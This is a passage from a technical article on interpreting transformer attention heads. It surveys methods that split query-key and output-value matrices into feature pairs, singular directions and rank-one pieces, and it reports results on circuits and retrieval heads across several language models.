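| Extra term in the denominator | 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | (−1/4, −1/8) |
| Gate on the result | 1/14, 1/7, 2/7 | (−1/7, −1/14) |

Normalising a vector with one entry leaves only its sign, so the keys 1, 2 and 3 all become 1 and the head can no longer distinguish its sources.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Interpretability researchers have also taken the two matrices apart. The score is linear in each vector separately, so if we write the destination's vector as a sum of features f_a and the source's as a sum of features g_b, the score is a sum over pairs:

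s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_aᵀ W_QK g_b / √d_head

In the three-token example, position 3's score with itself is 3 ln 2. Its vector (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). As the destination, (1, 0) contributes ln 2 with itself as the source and 2 ln 2 with (0, 1) as the source. The vector (0, 1) contributes nothing as a destination because the second row of W_QK is zero.

In 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used this expansion to add attention to their graphs of interacting features, which they obtained from sparse dictionaries. The feature pairs show which properties of the two positions made a head attend from one to the other. With 50 active features at each position, a single score in a single head has 2,500 terms, one for each pair. A large term may also be irrelevant, because the softmax cancels any term that raises the scores of all sources equally.

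Franco and colleagues avoid this last problem by testing the attention weight instead of the score. They take directions from W_QK itself, using its singular value decomposition, and trace one attention weight as follows:

1. Split the destination's vector into the outputs of the token embedding and of every earlier head and MLP layer.
2. Project each output onto each singular direction of W_QK. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
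3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, taking the competing sources into account.
4. Remove the highest-ranked candidates one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold.

They do the same for the source and then repeat the procedure for the earlier heads it identifies. The result is a circuit for a single prompt, obtained from one run of the model. Their improved method, called ACC++, gave much smaller circuits than its predecessor for indirect object identification, the task described earlier:

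| Model | Connections, earlier method | Connections, ACC++ | Signals judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Most signals used a single direction of W_QK. The circuits also differed between prompts for the same task. In GPT-2 they depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia more on details of wording. Across four languages, the models reused the same components but often sent different signals between them, so a list of heads would not have shown the difference.

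The last column of the table uses a low standard for interpretability. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and the signal counted as interpretable if a judge model matched the description to strongly activating texts more often than to random ones. Franco and colleagues intended this test to separate signal from noise, not to measure how good an explanation is.

Ahmad and colleagues apply the same decomposition to W_QK, the OV matrices and the MLP layers. They give every singular direction a mask between 0 and 1, and train the masks to preserve the model's predictions on a task while turning off as many directions as possible. For the OV matrices and MLP layers, they replace the part that a mask removes with inputs from an altered prompt, so later layers still receive vectors similar to those they normally receive.

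A small subset of directions was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, including in heads that earlier research had labelled "name movers" because they copy the right name in indirect object identification. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that one such head carries several overlapping functions. But singular directions are at right angles to each other by construction, and a model's functions may not be, so a single function that lies between two directions would look like two. The masks therefore give stronger evidence that parts of a head are inactive than that each remaining direction has a separate function.

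### Decomposing the weights across heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, without assuming that a computation belongs to one head. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. Unlike in a singular value decomposition, there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows, and the pieces don't have to be orthogonal.

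A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token. Training then scales down unimportant pieces, some at random and some in whichever combination changes the model's output most, and requires the output to stay close to the original. It also penalises the number of pieces in use.

The researchers decomposed a model with 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions. Of 38,912 available pieces, 9,972 were active at all, and an average token used 205. Because the W_Q matrices of all the heads in a layer are stacked together, one piece can contribute to several heads. For a query piece c and a key piece c′, the contribution to head h's QK matrix at distance Δ is

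v_c (u_c^h)ᵀ R_{−Δ} u_{c′}^h (v_{c′})ᵀ

Here v_c and v_{c′} are the directions that the query and key pieces read from the residual stream, and all heads share these directions. The vectors u_c^h and u_{c′}^h are the parts that the pieces write into head h's queries and keys. The second layer has 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces, so its attention scores reduce to 720 query-key pairs for all six heads.

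One pair accounts for most of that layer's attention to recent tokens. Both pieces are active on more than 96% of tokens, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. Although these heads all attend to recent tokens, they mostly read different information from them.

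The head that attended most strongly to the previous token gave it about 60% of its attention weight. This head also took part in a second behaviour, attending to earlier punctuation and line breaks, which used the same query piece but a different key piece. A third behaviour, which linked verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" or "there", occurred mostly in one head and to a lesser extent in another.

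Some of this sharing follows from the method. The penalty counts pieces, so one piece spanning six heads is penalised less than six pieces active on the same tokens, and removing that one piece can change all six heads. The experiment shows that the heads respond to a common direction in the residual stream. Whether they perform one function depends on how later layers use their outputs, which the researchers did not trace for these behaviours.

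The decomposition is also approximate. With every piece switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Scaling down unimportant pieces at random raised the loss to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. A search for the worst combination of pieces to remove changed the output distribution moderately after 20 steps (a KL divergence of 0.83) and severely after 160 steps (25.3). So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces cannot be removed safely, although the researchers doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

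### Building heads with readable values

Oskin changes the architecture so that researchers don't have to recover the model's features after training. He first tried to make the output readable by tying what each head writes to the token embeddings, so that every output would decode into words. But the heads learned to write nearly the same vector for any text, which helped predict common tokens without detecting anything in the text. He avoided this by bounding the values with a sigmoid, as described earlier, and leaving W_O free.

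In the deepest layers of his models, between 70% and 95% of the value entries were selective, and many responded to recognisable grammatical or semantic categories. He then combined these heads with MLP layers built from logical operations. Given "it was the best of times, it was the", one model predicted "worst", a prediction that decomposed into a unit for superlatives and a unit for negation.

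At 125 million parameters, quality was close to that of an ordinary model, but each design had only one training run. In the combined model, attention values in the early layers became constant, so there was nothing in them to interpret. Training also diverged when a small minority of heads remained ordinary and the rest were bounded.

### Is the head the right unit?

The definition gives a good reason to study heads separately. Each head has its own softmax, so mixing two heads generally changes what the layer computes. Tran and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, two layers that compute the same function have the same heads, apart from their order and changes of axes within each head. The division into heads is therefore a property of the function, unlike the division of a query into entries, which depends on the choice of axes.

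The theorem excludes heads with identical QK matrices, because moving part of one head's W_OV to the other doesn't change their combined output. This shows how a function can be spread across heads. A model also has a reason to use several heads, since a head with d_head = 128 can copy at most 128 dimensions of a source's vector. Copying all 768 dimensions of the previous token's vector would take all six heads in the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied. They suggest that the heads share the task to read more of the vector than a single head could.

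Conversely, a single head can perform several functions without any special coincidence, because W_QK is a sum of many rank-one parts and different texts can activate different parts. A head may attend to the previous token in one sentence and to a line break in another. It cannot do both independently within one row of the attention pattern, because all source positions in that row share the same softmax.

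Evidence from larger models supports using heads, but in groups. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that help a model answer questions about a fact hidden in a long text when it has to work out the answer from the fact's meaning instead of copying a word from it. They scored each head by how much it adds to the logit of the correct answer y from each source position:

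φ_ij = A_ij (row y of W_U) W_OV x_j

The score is higher if these contributions come from the hidden fact rather than the surrounding text. In one example, a head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention but adds almost nothing to the logit of the answer, "Yuki". Another head gives it only 8% but adds 1.3 to the logit, so a method based on attention alone would choose the wrong head.

The experiments covered six models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. Heads were disabled by replacing their queries with an average one. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an earlier attention-based method lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. Recall of facts learned in training and simple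 arithmetic remained intact, so disabling the highest-scoring heads did not impair every ability.

Using the OV matrix did not help in every model. When the researchers scored heads by attention alone and kept everything else the same, the method worked less well on three models, about equally well on two, and better on Gemma-3-27B when they disabled many heads. Its rankings of individual heads were also unreliable. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three of the top ten in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by directly measured causal effect. The researchers therefore treat the selected heads as a set that works together, not as heads that each matter alone.

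All these methods depend on the formalism, which is the argument for keeping it. Feature pairs, singular directions and rank-one pieces are ways of writing W_QK and W_OV as sums, and Gema and colleagues' score is one term of the path expansion, applied to models far larger than those the expansion was written for. The formulas remain exact however the matrices are divided. If a head turns out to be too large or too small a unit, researchers can regroup the terms and keep the definition.

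Exact formulas can still leave most of a large model unexplained. They give a head's contribution once we know the vectors it reads, but MLP layers produce much of what those vectors contain. Gates and normalised queries make more of the computation depend on the text. The finer methods haven't yet been shown to overcome these problems at scale. The share of signals that Franco and colleagues judged interpretable was lowest in Gemma-2 2B, their largest model, although three models from different families can't establish a trend. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has only 24 heads, and their detailed study of attention covers three behaviours, all in one layer.
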